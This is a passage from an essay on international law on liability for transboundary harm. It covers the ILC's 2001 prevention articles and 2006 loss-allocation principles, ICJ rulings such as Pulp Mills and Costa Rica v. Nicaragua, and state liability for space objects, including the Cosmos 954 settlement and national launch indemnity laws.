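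If the two governments have not agreed within six months on how to settle their dispute, either can insist on a fact-finding commission. Each government names one member, and those two choose a chair from a third country. If one government refuses to name anyone, the other can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a single investigator. The governments must consider the report in good faith, but they don't have to follow it. Switzerland had wanted a right to then seek a binding decision from a judge, while many ILC members opposed any compulsory settlement.

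The downstream government can do more if it learns of the tanks without having been notified. Under article 11 it can present its evidence and ask to be notified, and if the upstream government refuses, it can demand consultations. During the consultations, the upstream government must, if asked, reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", suspend the activity for a reasonable period. The phrase "where appropriate" considerably weakens the duty to suspend. Pellet had objected to the same phrase in the article on emergency planning, calling it an escape clause.

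During the debate in July 2000, Raul Goco of the Philippines asked what his government could do with the articles. His country had no nuclear power, but several reactors stood at the southern tip of Taiwan, close to the northern Philippines. The record of the debate contains no direct answer. Setting aside Taiwan's disputed status, the Philippines could have asked for the risk assessment and consultations, and article 17 would have entitled it to an immediate warning of any emergency. It could not have used the articles to close the reactors or to make the other government pay for an accident that happened despite proper precautions.

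Pellet called the draft slightly "limp". Robert Rosenstock of the United States thought it was the most the ILC could achieve for now. Both were probably right, since governments had already shown how little they would accept on liability.

### Why governments accepted a duty to take care

A government can largely control whether it meets a duty of conduct. It decides how many inspectors to hire and which permits to refuse, but it can't guarantee that a weld will hold. It can also estimate the cost in advance, because the company pays for most of the precautions and the government pays for a working system of permits and inspections. If the government had to pay for the accident itself, the cost would depend on how much damage the accident did, and good regulation could make an accident less likely but couldn't rule one out.

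Under the articles, a state of origin generally "does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences". It owes more care when the hazard is greater and when it has more resources, but even a poor state must monitor dangerous plants on its territory.

Developing countries shared the worry about foreign companies' factories that Sucharitkul had raised in 1982, and the gas disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, had since given them an example. According to Pemmaraju, Barboza proposed in 1989 that a state should have obligations only if it knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. He later changed this to a presumption that the state knew, unless there was evidence to the contrary, and many developing countries objected. They could more easily accept a duty that took their capabilities into account.

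In 1998 the ILC asked governments what should happen if a state failed in its duty of prevention. Rao (1999) summarised their replies in *Second report on international liability for injurious consequences*. Japan stressed that the obligation was one of conduct, not result, and placed any breach under state responsibility. The United Kingdom and Austria also thought that a breach could make a state responsible. China said that if a state had taken due care and damage happened anyway, the operator had to pay. China, Cuba, Egypt and India opposed penalties for states that were willing to comply but unable to.

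Some governments wanted stronger articles. Argentina argued that a state should have to make reparation even if it had fully complied with the duty of care. Bangladesh thought that a state which permits hazardous activities must be presumed able to deal with the consequences, however poor it is. Mexico warned that dealing with prevention separately from liability could weaken prevention, because rules without clear consequences are easier to ignore. Mexico's concern was reasonable, but waiting for agreement on liability might have resulted in no articles at all.

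The ILC also defended putting prevention first on principle, arguing that money often cannot restore what an accident has destroyed. This is a good argument for taking precautions but a weak one against compensating people when the precautions fail.

The flexibility that made the duty acceptable also makes a breach harder to prove. Rao thought the state of origin should carry more of the burden of showing that it had taken care, but none of the nineteen articles contains such a rule.

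If the upstream government took every reasonable step and the tank split anyway, the downstream government would have no claim for compensation under the articles. The townspeople could still sue the company. Article 15 keeps the 1996 rule that the upstream state's courts must be equally open to them, although the state may require foreign claimants to post a bond for court costs.

But the article guarantees only equal access. If local law requires proof of negligence, the foreign claimants have to prove it too, and they would probably lose if the flaw was undetectable. Even under strict liability, $30 million of the damage would stay unpaid, as it would have before the ILC wrote the articles.

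### The duty in court

The duty of prevention reached the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in a dispute over the River Uruguay, which forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on the river's bank, despite Argentina's strenuous objections (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). Argentina filed its case in May 2006 (ICJ 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*). The mill, which belonged to the Finnish company Botnia, opened in November 2007, more than two years before the judgment.

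A 1975 treaty between the two countries required Uruguay to inform their joint river commission before approving such a project. The International Court of Justice (2010) found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations under the treaty, and by eleven votes to three that it had not breached its substantive obligations. The court awarded Argentina no money and held that declaring the procedural breach was sufficient satisfaction. According to Pemmaraju, the court also confirmed that Argentina had no veto and that Uruguay could go ahead at its own risk.

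The judgment strengthened the general law even though the breach was of a bilateral treaty. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, points out that the court linked notification to due diligence and made environmental impact assessment a requirement of customary law for activities that might cause cross-border harm. States outside the 1975 treaty must therefore assess such projects too. But the court left the content of the assessment largely to each state, much as the ILC had done.

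Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, criticised the separation of procedural from substantive duties as artificial, because it ruled out any remedy beyond satisfaction. They are right that this gives governments little incentive to notify, since a government that fails to do so may face only a reprimand, years after the plant has opened. But compensation requires a loss, and the judges had not found that the mill harmed the river in breach of Uruguay's obligations.

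In December 2015 the court decided two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua along the San Juan River. Nicaragua had dredged the river, and Costa Rica had built a road beside it. Neither country proved that the other's project had caused significant cross-border harm. The court still held that Costa Rica should have assessed the road's environmental impact before starting work, because the road risked causing such harm. The dredging carried no such risk and so did not meet the scope test, which meant Nicaragua did not have to assess the dredging's impact or notify and consult Costa Rica.

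Nicaragua eventually paid, but for something else. Its government had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by setting up a military camp and digging channels on Costa Rican territory, as Fox News reported. It had removed nearly 300 trees and cleared 6.19 hectares of vegetation, according to JURIST's *UN court* (2018). Costa Rica claimed $6.7 million, as The Citizen's *UN court says Nicaragua must pay Costa Rica $380,000* noted. In February 2018 the court awarded $378,890.59, less than 6 percent of the claim.

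| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lost environmental goods and services | $120,000.00 |
| Restoring the wetland | $2,708.39 |
| Costa Rica's costs and expenses | $236,032.16 |
| Interest before the judgment | $20,150.04 |
| Total | $378,890.59 |

In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), the International Court of Justice set compensation for environmental damage for the first time. The court required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. Nicaragua paid on 8 March 2018, more than three weeks before the deadline, according to ESCR-Net, a human rights network.

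The award is useful evidence that a court can put a price on damaged wetland and that a government will pay it, but it gives little support to state liability. Nicaragua's own government did the damage, on another country's territory and in breach of international law, so it owed reparation under the ordinary rules of state responsibility. No private company was involved, and Nicaragua could not claim to have been a careful regulator.

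## The 2006 principles: the operator pays first

In 2002, a year after finishing the prevention articles, the ILC returned to the question it had put off in 1997 of who pays when an accident happens anyway. Rao stayed on as special rapporteur. His first report, in the ILC's yearbook for 2003, dealt with the "legal regime for allocation of loss". The word "liability" stayed in the official name of the topic but not in the title of the text the ILC eventually produced.

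The new wording made the subject easier to agree on. A liability rule has to name someone who owes the money, whereas a scheme for allocating a loss can split it between the company, its insurer, the rest of the industry and the state without anyone conceding in advance that the state owes anything. The International Law Commission described its plan as "spreading the loss among multiple actors, including as appropriate the State". According to the Commission's *Summary record of the 2873rd meeting* (2006), Rao also reminded his colleagues that the Sixth Committee had rejected the 1996 draft, and he did not want his own text to be rejected too.

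Martti Koskenniemi of Finland disliked how the change had affected the debate. He said lawyers in the Sixth Committee had learned to discuss pollution as economists do, and he asked what had become of the victims' rights. The best economic solution was sometimes to leave the loss where it fell, in practice on the people downstream.

The ILC adopted a first version in 2004, sent it to governments for comment, and adopted the final version in August 2006. The preamble and eight principles fill four pages in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006).

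### Scope, damage and the operator

Principle 1 gives the 2006 principles the same scope as the 2001 articles. The ILC also assumed that the state of origin had met all its duties of prevention. The principles therefore address the hard case described earlier, in which the government was careful but the tank had an undetectable flaw.

Principle 2 defines damage broadly to include deaths, injuries, lost property, harm to the environment itself, and the reasonable cost of restoring it and responding to the emergency. The Trail Smelter tribunal refused to award business losses in 1938, but under the 2006 commentary, a hotel or a fishing fleet may be able to claim income lost because a spill fouled the coast.

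Harm to the environment itself is harder to price, and often nobody owns what was damaged. Governments and other public bodies can sue as trustees in such cases, according to the commentary, which offers less guidance on price. After two tankers collided in 1985 and spilled 1,000 tonnes of oil into Italian waters, Italy claimed 5,000 million lire for ecological damage. An appeal court rejected the experts' calculation, which estimated how many fish the polluted waters could have produced, and awarded 2,100 million lire based on its own view of what was fair.

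The most important definition is of the operator, "any person in command or control of the activity" when the incident happens. The test is factual, so a court would ask who actually used, controlled and directed the plant at that moment. The permit holder can qualify, as can a parent company that actually ran the operation, but an employee at the controls does not. A firm that sold the plant years earlier normally would not qualify either. The operator can be a public body, and the International Law Commission expressly accepted that it can be a state.

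Governments may still make someone other than the operator liable. For oil tankers, the main treaty directs claims to the shipowner, even when a charterer is operating the ship. The commentary bases this on a broader principle that whoever had the most effective control of the risk or is able to provide compensation should pay first. These can be different people, as when a small contractor controls a dangerous process for a rich customer, and the commentary does not rank the two tests.

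Principle 3 sets out the purposes of the text, above all "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims. Under the commentary, compensation can be adequate "even if it is less than full", as long as it is not arbitrary and grossly disproportionate to the damage.

### Principle 4: who should pay, and in what order

Principle 4 contains the payment scheme. Under its first paragraph, each state should take the measures needed to make prompt and adequate compensation available to victims abroad. The state's job is to make sure that a working system exists, though the commentary adds that it "is not necessarily obliged to pay such compensation".

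The second paragraph puts liability on the operator or, where appropriate, another person or entity, without proof of fault. The International Law Commission's two main reasons were that someone who creates a serious risk for profit should bear the consequences, and that outsiders can hardly prove negligence inside a complex plant whose workings the industry keeps secret. The 2006 text goes further than the 1996 working group, which had hesitated to apply strict liability to such a wide range of activities.

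Victims must still prove that the accident caused their loss. The commentary calls causation "a highly discretionary and unpredictable branch of law". A farmer could therefore find it hard to prove that a leak 200 kilometres away caused a failed harvest. Some governments wanted to lighten or shift this burden. Michael Matheson of the United States objected that without proof of a causal link, every operator could be presumed liable for every loss.

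The second paragraph also lets states attach conditions, limits and exceptions to the operator's liability. Under existing treaties, victims usually do not have to prove fault, and in return the operator's liability is capped, which makes it easier to insure. Most of these treaties remove the cap if the operator was at fault. Operators are also typically not liable for damage caused by war, an exceptional natural disaster, a third party's deliberate wrongdoing or compliance with an order from the authorities of the injured state.

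The ILC warned that a low ceiling on the operator's liability could become "a licence to pollute", and wrote that any limit must be consistent with prompt and adequate compensation. But it proposed no minimum figure, and it is hard to see how one figure could have suited both fireworks factories and nuclear reactors.

Under the third paragraph, an operator should have to hold insurance, a bond or some other financial guarantee, because a right to sue a company without assets is worth little. How much cover is available depends on how well the insurer can estimate the likelihood of an accident, the number of claims that would follow and the number of people who would make them, including people abroad. Stricter liability and higher ceilings raise premiums. The commentary leaves each state to set its own minimum and mentions that national law may let victims claim directly from the insurer.

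The fourth paragraph recommends industry-wide funds "in appropriate cases". Companies in the same business would pay into a common pool, which would pay out if one of them had an accident.

If the earlier measures are not enough, the fifth paragraph provides that "the State of origin should also ensure that additional financial resources are made available." This is the closest the ILC came in 2006 to residual state liability, but it falls well short. The word "should" makes it a recommendation, and a state can ensure that money is available without paying it itself. According to the commentary, the paragraph does not directly require a government fund.

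A government could take the money from its own budget, as states have done for nuclear energy, or collect contributions from operators or from businesses that benefit from the activity, as in oil shipping. For very unusual activities with only a few operators, the commentary suggests taxing consumers of the product. Frontier AI, which only a handful of companies develop, would probably be one of these activities.

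### Why the state's share is blank

Before writing the principles, the ILC reviewed existing treaties and national laws. It concluded that "State liability is accepted essentially in the case of outer space activities". For everything else, it put primary liability on the operator. The word "essentially" allows for some schemes to which governments contribute, but in those schemes the operator normally pays first.

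The ILC says it did not fix the state's share of the loss because the principles are general and residual. They cover very different activities and apply where no specific treaty does, so the right division will vary. This is a fair reason for not setting a percentage, but a weaker one for giving the state no definite obligation, because a general text can include a default rule that later treaties can change. The 1996 draft had at least obliged the two governments to negotiate over compensation if either asked.

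Matheson gave a more convincing explanation in May 2006. According to the International Law Commission, he said states were not prepared to accept "such generic State liability for private activities".

### A $20 billion accident

A hypothetical accident shows how the layers fit together. A privately owned chemical plant explodes, and a toxic cloud drifts over a city across the border, causing $20 billion in damage there. The state of origin had followed the principles quite closely. It had made the operator strictly liable, required $1 billion of insurance, capped the operator's liability at the same amount, and set up an industry fund that pays up to $3 billion per accident.

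| Layer | Amount | Source of the legal duty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and its insurer | $1 billion | National law on strict liability |
| Industry fund | $3 billion | National law setting up the fund |
| Remainder | $16 billion | None |

Nobody is legally bound to pay the remaining $16 billion, because the operator and the fund have both reached their limits. Under principle 4 the government should find more money, but no binding rule requires it to. Even the first $4 billion is due only because national law requires it. If the government had ignored the principles and passed no such law, the victims might have had to prove negligence to get anything.

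The affected state would have a good argument that the government had not followed the principles. A $1 billion cap on a plant that can do $20 billion of damage is hard to reconcile with adequate compensation, and paying 20 cents on the dollar looks grossly disproportionate. But no court or arbitrator has the job of deciding this, and even if the affected state won the argument, the government would not owe it any money.

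The foreign victims might not get the whole $4 billion, because the principles give them no priority over domestic victims, though they also bar the government from putting its own citizens first. If the explosion also did $5 billion of damage at home, and all the victims shared the money in proportion to their losses, the foreign victims would receive $3.2 billion and $16.8 billion of their losses would remain unpaid.

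Without the cap, the company would owe the remaining $16 billion under national law, and the state would still owe nothing. Victims could then try to seize the company's factories and bank accounts, though a claim that large would bankrupt most companies.

If the state itself operates the plant, for instance through a ministry, the law that makes operators strictly liable would make the government liable. Without a cap, the victims would have a claim for the full $16 billion against a government that can probably pay it by raising taxes. A cap that also covers public operators would leave the gap as large as before. State ownership alone does not make the state the operator, because the operator is whoever commands or controls the plant, and that may well be a separate state-owned company.

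The outcome would change most if the government had failed to regulate, for example if inspectors had reported the faulty reactor vessel and the ministry had done nothing. The ordinary rules of state responsibility would then apply alongside the principles. Under those rules, reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act", as the court held in the Chorzów Factory case of the 1920s. The cap in national law would not limit this claim, so the affected state could demand the $16 billion, but it would have to prove that the ministry had been careless and that this had caused the damage.

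So a government that regulates well can owe nothing for an explosion that would cost a careless government $16 billion. This gives governments a reason to regulate well, but the people in the city lose the same amount either way.

### What governments wanted changed

Governments first discussed the 2004 draft in the Sixth Committee that autumn. The United Nations' *Topical summary of the discussion held in the Sixth Committee* (2005) does not name the delegations, but it shows a clear split over the state's role. Some delegations wanted the state to have a "more decisive" role. They argued that international law is mainly addressed to states, not companies, and that a state's duty under the Corfu Channel judgment not to knowingly let its territory be used against others obliged it to compensate. The second argument stretches that judgment a long way, because no one knows in advance that a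 well-run plant will have an accident.

Other delegations thought the draft already asked too much of governments, because private companies carried out most of the activities it covered. Some objected to the "hint of residual State liability" in the last paragraph of principle 4. They proposed limiting that paragraph to extremely dangerous activities, or stating in the text itself that governments did not have to set up funds. They pointed out that state funding was exceptional and came mainly after nuclear accidents. The ILC left that clarification in the commentary and did not limit the paragraph to extremely dangerous activities.

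Nine governments also sent written replies, which appear in the United Nations' *Comments and observations received from Governments* (2006). The United States called the principles "innovative and aspirational" and denied that they described current law or practice. The United Kingdom wanted a non-binding text and supported the premise that ignoring the principles would not make a state responsible. It worried that "significant" harm was too low a threshold and suggested "serious" instead. It also asked how to stop victims from recovering the same loss twice, once from the operator and once through a claim against the state.

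The Netherlands, by contrast, read the same draft as obliging states to regulate compensation, and even as making them liable to pay one another, and it welcomed both. It was "pleasantly surprised" that the ILC had agreed on so much, given the positions governments had taken. In the general comments, no other government came as close to accepting that states themselves should be responsible for compensation. The Czech Republic read the draft more accurately, observing that a state takes on no direct obligation to compensate and undertakes only to set up a domestic system that provides compensation.

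The Dutch government also asked the ILC to delete the words "as far as possible" from the preamble's passage on compensation. The final text omits them, but this matters little because the preamble is not binding either.

In its reply, Pakistan wanted compensation to be paid by the operator "and not by the State in which he or she operates", and it preferred an alternative version of principle 4 that Rao had drafted. It also proposed an international authority to compensate victims efficiently. Uzbekistan preferred the same alternative because it put more of the burden on operators, but also called for a single UN convention on the international liability of states. These positions are not strictly contradictory, but they show that a government could easily support a convention on state liability and still want companies to pay.

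Mexico stressed that an innocent victim should not have to bear the loss. If the text remained a set of principles, Mexico wanted the ILC to rewrite principles 4 to 8 as rules instead of recommendations.

### Binding rules or a text governments would accept

Several members of the International Law Commission (ILC) agreed with Mexico. According to the ILC, Djamchid Momtaz of Iran proposed a framework convention centred on the operator's strict liability. He also defended the last paragraph of principle 4, because he thought governments' conduct after the oil spills on western Europe's coasts had confirmed its value. Constantin Economides of Greece warned that governments could set aside and forget a non-binding text. He added that if some of the principles were already customary law, rewriting them as recommendations would weaken them.

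Paula Escarameia of Portugal believed that all but the most powerful states wanted a binding convention, and that the principles could become one within twenty years. Matheson disagreed about what states wanted at the time. By his count, a substantial majority of the governments that had commented on the question supported non-binding recommendations. His evidence was better because it rested on a count, but he also assumed that governments that had stayed silent were content.

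Matheson's main argument was that if the ILC wrote in principle 4 that a state "shall" ensure adequate compensation, it would create state liability for private accidents without using the term. A state that left the $16 billion unpaid would have broken an obligation, and under the ordinary rules it would owe reparation for the breach. He thought governments would notice this and their support would collapse. He also thought the principles could be as ambitious as they were only because they were not obligations.

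The International Law Commission's official reasons for choosing principles over a binding text are milder. In its commentary, it wrote that different activities need different arrangements, that countries differ in their legal systems and wealth, and that a binding text would have required them to harmonise their laws. It expected more governments to accept the substance in the form of principles. It also declined to say which parts were already customary law, leaving governments to argue about that.

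Koskenniemi accepted the conclusion reluctantly. He thought the most powerful interests usually win when everything is negotiable. But he considered a "binding" convention made up of non-binding promises worse than an honest declaration, and he called it a melancholy fact that states would not accept binding rules. Xue Hanqin of China found this too cynical. She said the difficulty was often a conflict between the interests of two states, not just between an industry and its victims.

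Cases collected by the ILC show that when payment is left to voluntary arrangements and private lawsuits, victims can recover little of what they lost or wait years for it. In 1979 the Ixtoc I oil well blew out in the Bay of Campeche, off Mexico. A Mexican state-owned company controlled the rig, and an American company owned it. The cleanup cost $12.5 million, and the fishing and tourism industries lost an estimated $400 million. The American company settled for $4.14 million, about 1 percent of the total, and no one determined who was legally liable. After the Bhopal gas disaster, India claimed over $1 billion from Union Carbide and settled for $470 million. The litigation over the tanker *Amoco Cadiz*, which polluted the coast of Brittany in 1978, took 13 years.

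The ILC tried to deal with such delays in Principle 6. It keeps the rule of equal access to the courts from the earlier drafts, and adds that states may set up international claims procedures that are quick and cheap. Victims should also get the information they need to sue. The ILC admitted some truth in the criticism that suing abroad can be "very complex, costly and ultimately devoid of guarantee of success".

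Two other principles set out more specific steps for governments. Under principle 5, the state of origin must promptly warn its neighbours of an accident and ensure a response, and the neighbours must limit the damage on their side. This can reduce the cost of the accident, but it does not determine who pays. Principle 7 encourages treaties for particular industries, with industry or state funds to cover what the operator cannot pay. Matheson thought the most important thing the principles could do was prompt governments to conclude such treaties.

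Rao defended non-binding principles on practical grounds. He had first favoured a very strongly worded convention, until people warned him that governments would never ratify it. In India he had seen courts apply principles such as "the polluter pays", and he thought judges were more likely to use a good set of principles than an unratified treaty. Xue pointed out that many existing compensation conventions had very few parties. If a new convention had attracted as few, victims would not have been compensated under it either.

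This is persuasive about the last $16 billion, but less so about the first $4 billion. A government can be certain of its ability to require insurance for plants, make operators strictly liable and open the courts, much like the permits and inspections it had accepted in 2001. According to the United Nations, some delegations in the Sixth Committee had suggested that the prevention articles should at least include a duty to take the measures needed for compensation. If drafted narrowly, this duty would have made a state responsible for failing to pass the laws, but not for all the losses those laws failed to cover. Xue observed that most countries had no well-developed legislation of this kind, which suggests why states would have resisted even this duty, and also that it would have had some effect.

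The choice of form made little difference to how governments received the text. The UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) recalled that the ILC had recommended turning the prevention articles into a convention. The ILC cast the 2006 principles as a declaration instead. According to Pemmaraju, the General Assembly took note of both the articles and the principles.

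## Outer space and the deep seabed: state liability accepted and refused

A government must authorise and supervise a company that launches a satellite, and must sponsor a company's application to mine the ocean floor beyond any country's waters. If a private rocket falls on a foreign town, the launching state owes full compensation however careful it was, but if a private mining operation ruins a foreign fishery, the sponsoring state owes nothing unless it neglected its own duties. The ILC treated space as the exception in 2006. Because the two arrangements are similar, the seabed is where one would most expect governments to have copied the space rule.

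### The treaties of 1967 and 1972

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies, which a state must authorise and continually supervise. Under Article VII, a state that launches a space object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or launch site is liable for damage the object does to another state or its people.

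According to Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, most lawyers read article VI as attributing everything a private company does in space to its national state. This reverses the ordinary rule that a company's conduct is not attributed to the state, but the ILC's commentary on state responsibility allows for specific undertakings of this kind. Pedrazzi had argued for a narrower reading, under which a state that properly authorised and supervised a company would not be responsible for the company's violations. The disagreement matters less for damage on the ground, because liability for it doesn't depend on anyone having broken a rule.

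The drafters of Article VII deliberately left out most of what a claimant would need to know, including whether the claimant had to prove fault. Dembling (1997), a former American delegate to the UN's legal subcommittee on outer space, recalled in *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* that the subcommittee wanted "maximum results in a minimum time" before anyone landed on the Moon. The subcommittee therefore put a broad article on liability into the treaty and left the details to a separate agreement.

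That agreement was the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), or Liability Convention. Article II makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the surface of the earth or to aircraft in flight. The claimant has to prove that the object caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. The launching state can reduce what it owes only by proving that the claimant state or its people caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence, and it loses that defence if its own activity broke international law. Liability depends on fault when one state's space object damages another's away from the earth's surface, such as in a collision in orbit.

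Compensation must restore the victims to the condition they would have been in without the damage, and Christol (2001) confirms that it has no ceiling. If a falling rocket had done the $20 billion of damage in the earlier chemical plant example, the launching state would have owed all of it. If several states had launched the rocket together, the affected state could have collected the whole sum from any one of them.

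The convention doesn't mention private launches, which became important only years after it entered into force. It still covers nearly all of them, because the state whose territory the rocket leaves always counts as a launching state. Pedrazzi reports that, in the prevailing view, a company's launch from a platform on the high seas is also covered, because article VI makes it a launch by the company's national state.

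The convention does not make a launching state liable to its own nationals or to foreigners it has invited to the launch area. It defines "damage" as death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property, and lawyers disagree about whether a satellite jamming another country's radio signals, with no other harm, would count.

The claims procedure is the weakest part. A government presents its claim through diplomatic channels, and nobody has to sue in the launching state's courts first. If a year of talks produces no settlement, either side can insist on a three-member claims commission. But the commission's award is binding only if both states have agreed to this. Otherwise they need only consider it in good faith.

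### Why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed

The Soviet Union wanted to ban private activity in space, while the United States wanted companies to be free to operate there. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty was a compromise that allowed companies to operate in space if a state took responsibility for them. The American government accepted this condition long before private launches were common.

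Liability without fault met little resistance. In an earlier article, *A Liability Treaty for Outer Space Activities* (1970), Dembling defended it for much the same reasons that the ILC later gave for making operators strictly liable. He also considered a presumption of negligence, but the launching state could have rebutted it by showing that it had acted reasonably. Courts judge reasonableness largely by experience with similar activities, and there was very little experience with rockets.

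Agreement on the rest took until 1971. Herbert Reis, the chief American negotiator from 1967, called the talks one of the most difficult and lengthy treaty negotiations since 1945. In *Some Reflection on the Liability Convention for Outer Space* (1978), he wrote that the United States wanted prompt and fair payment for American citizens injured by foreign debris. He thought that if they had only article VII to rely on, their chances of compensation were "at best obscure and at worst slim". The United States was therefore negotiating as a possible victim as well as a launching state, and so was the Soviet Union, since American satellites could fall on it too.

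The Soviet Union was nevertheless slow to engage and left Hungary to put forward the proposals. Hungary's draft excused damage caused by natural disasters and sent disputes to a committee with equal numbers from each side, which could easily have deadlocked. It also measured compensation by the law of the launching state. Hailbronner (1970), in *Liability for Damage Caused by Spacecraft*, warned that the launching state could then pass a special act reducing what it owed. The communist governments wanted to leave nuclear damage to a separate treaty.

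Of the five drafts under discussion, only the American one capped liability. The US delegate argued that every multilateral agreement on liability had some limit, and cited bilateral agreements on port visits by the nuclear ship *Savannah*, which set a limit of $500 million. India's delegate replied that the nuclear treaties included elaborate rules on safety and inspection and that most reactors stood far from cities, whereas nobody knew what precautions launching states would take. A large majority of governments opposed the cap.

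Hailbronner thought it was a mistake to leave liability unlimited, because the fear of financial disaster could keep smaller countries out of space. But those countries mostly saw themselves as potential victims and wanted no limit. The Soviet Union did not support the cap proposed by the United States either, although it wanted limited liability for nuclear accidents.

By early 1969 the talks had stalled. India then invited the United States, the Soviet Union, Belgium and Hungary to informal discussions in New Delhi, and Reis doubted that there would have been a convention without those discussions. He also gave much of the credit to Heinrich Haymerle, the Austrian chairman of the UN's outer space committee.

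The final terms suggest how both sides could accept them. The United States dropped its proposed cap on liability. The Soviet side dropped its demands for an exception for natural disasters, for the use of the launching state's law and for the exclusion of nuclear damage. But it had refused throughout to let a third party impose a settlement, and it largely won that point. It therefore accepted unlimited liability but could still refuse to pay any particular claim.

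The General Assembly endorsed the Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects in November 1971 by 93 votes to none, with Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden abstaining (Foster, 2016).

Governments also found it easier to accept liability because they mostly expected to be paying for accidents in their own space programmes. Hailbronner complained that the delegates talked as if only states would ever be active in space. He predicted that companies would soon need primary liability and compulsory insurance, with the state as a backstop.

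The accidents so far had also been trivial. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) cites a newspaper's count of at least 45 cases before July 1979 in which pieces of one country's rockets, missiles or satellites turned up in another. The only known casualty, according to the newspaper, was a cow in Cuba.

### Cosmos 954

Canada, which had abstained in 1971, became the first country to make a claim. Cosmos 954 was a Soviet military satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. On 24 January 1978, it broke up over north-western Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that day that the debris could cause only insignificant local pollution. All but two of the fragments that search teams later recovered were radioactive, some lethally.

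The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, which covered only its extra expenses and not the staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. It did not claim interest or the estimated $3 million that the United States spent on helping.

*Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), a page from Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces both the claim and the settlement. Canada relied first on the Liability Convention. This claim was difficult to make because the satellite had injured nobody and hit no buildings. Canada argued that dangerous debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that international law required Canada to limit the harm by cleaning up. It added that the Soviet Union had given no warning of the re-entry and had been slow to answer urgent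 questions about the reactor.

Canada also relied on general international law, in case the treaties were not enough. It argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty merely by coming down on its territory, which Schwartz and Berlin considered extremely weak. More ambitiously, it argued that absolute liability had become a general principle of law for all high-risk activities. If so, the liability rule that the ILC had begun looking for in the year of the crash already existed.

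The Soviet Union never had to answer these arguments before a tribunal. After three rounds of talks in 1980, the two governments signed a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite. This was just under half the claim and about 21 percent of the operation's cost.

The protocol has three short articles, none of which refers to the Liability Convention or to a duty to pay. The Soviet Union therefore did not admit that it was liable, that a clean-up counts as damage, or that Canada's figures were right. The payment was similar in form to the $2 million that the United States paid Japan ex gratia after the nuclear test of 1954. But Canada, unlike Japan, had a treaty to rely on, so it did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. The treaty probably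 also made it harder for the Soviet Union to offer nothing, though we cannot tell how much harder from one negotiated sum.

The United States was more willing to accept liability when its space station, Skylab, was about to fall in July 1979. NASA's general counsel said, "no question that the United States will pay damages" if a claimant showed that Skylab had caused them. Debris landed in the Australian desert without hurting anyone, and Australia made no claim.

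In 1992 the General Assembly cleared up one of the questions left open by Cosmos 954 when it adopted principles on nuclear power in space, under which compensation includes the documented costs of search, recovery and clean-up. The principles are not binding, but Pedrazzi gives them great weight in interpreting the convention. Governments had accepted unlimited liability, but as of 2008 none had faced a claim for billions. Pedrazzi notes that Canada's was the only international claim based on the convention by then, and that no claims commission had ever met.

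### Passing the cost back to the launch company

The treaties determine what the launching state owes other states but leave it free to recover the money from whoever caused the damage. Governments were arranging such recovery among themselves before the convention existed. In 1964, for example, Australia agreed to let a European rocket organisation launch from its territory on terms that indemnified Australia against any loss and any claims.

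National launch laws now do the same with companies. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and must normally buy insurance for the "maximum probable loss" to get one. The FAA calculates this amount for each type of launch so that the chance of injuries and damage to outsiders exceeding it is about one in ten million. The law caps the required cover at $500 million. Under a scheme that Congress created in 1988, the government pays successful claims above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, if Congress votes the money. The company is liable for anything beyond that. Congress has granted this indemnity for limited periods and has repeatedly renewed it.

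Suppose a private rocket launched from Florida crashes into a foreign port and causes $800 million in damage, and the FAA required $200 million of insurance. The United States owes the affected state $800 million under the convention. Within the United States, the insurer pays the first $200 million and taxpayers pay the other $600 million. If Congress refused to appropriate the money, the company would lose its indemnity, but the United States would still owe the affected state the full amount.

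Under international law, a state may not use its own legislation as an excuse for failing to carry out a treaty. The American launch act therefore can't limit American liability under the Liability Convention, although some people at international meetings had argued that it did, regardless of the treaty, according to *The legal consequences of the U.S legislative implementation of the Liability Convention* (Larsen, 2010). A domestic cap decides how much of the loss the company bears, and the state bears the rest.

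Other governments divide the cost in similar ways. Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986 required operators to indemnify the government for any claims against it, at first without limit. Since 2015 the government has capped the indemnity at €60 million for standard missions, after companies complained that nobody could insure an unlimited amount. Under France's space law of 2008, the state can recover what it pays abroad from the operator only up to roughly the same amount, unless the operator caused the damage deliberately.

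So launching states now have a domestic arrangement much like the one the ILC recommended in 2006, except that the state is legally bound to pay whatever the operator and its insurer do not. Article XXVII of the Liability Convention lets any party leave on a year's notice, yet the main launching states have stayed even though private companies now carry out many of their launches. Their decision to stay is better evidence that governments can tolerate liability for private ventures than their signatures in 1972, when they were thinking mainly of their own rockets.

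### The sponsoring state on the deep seabed

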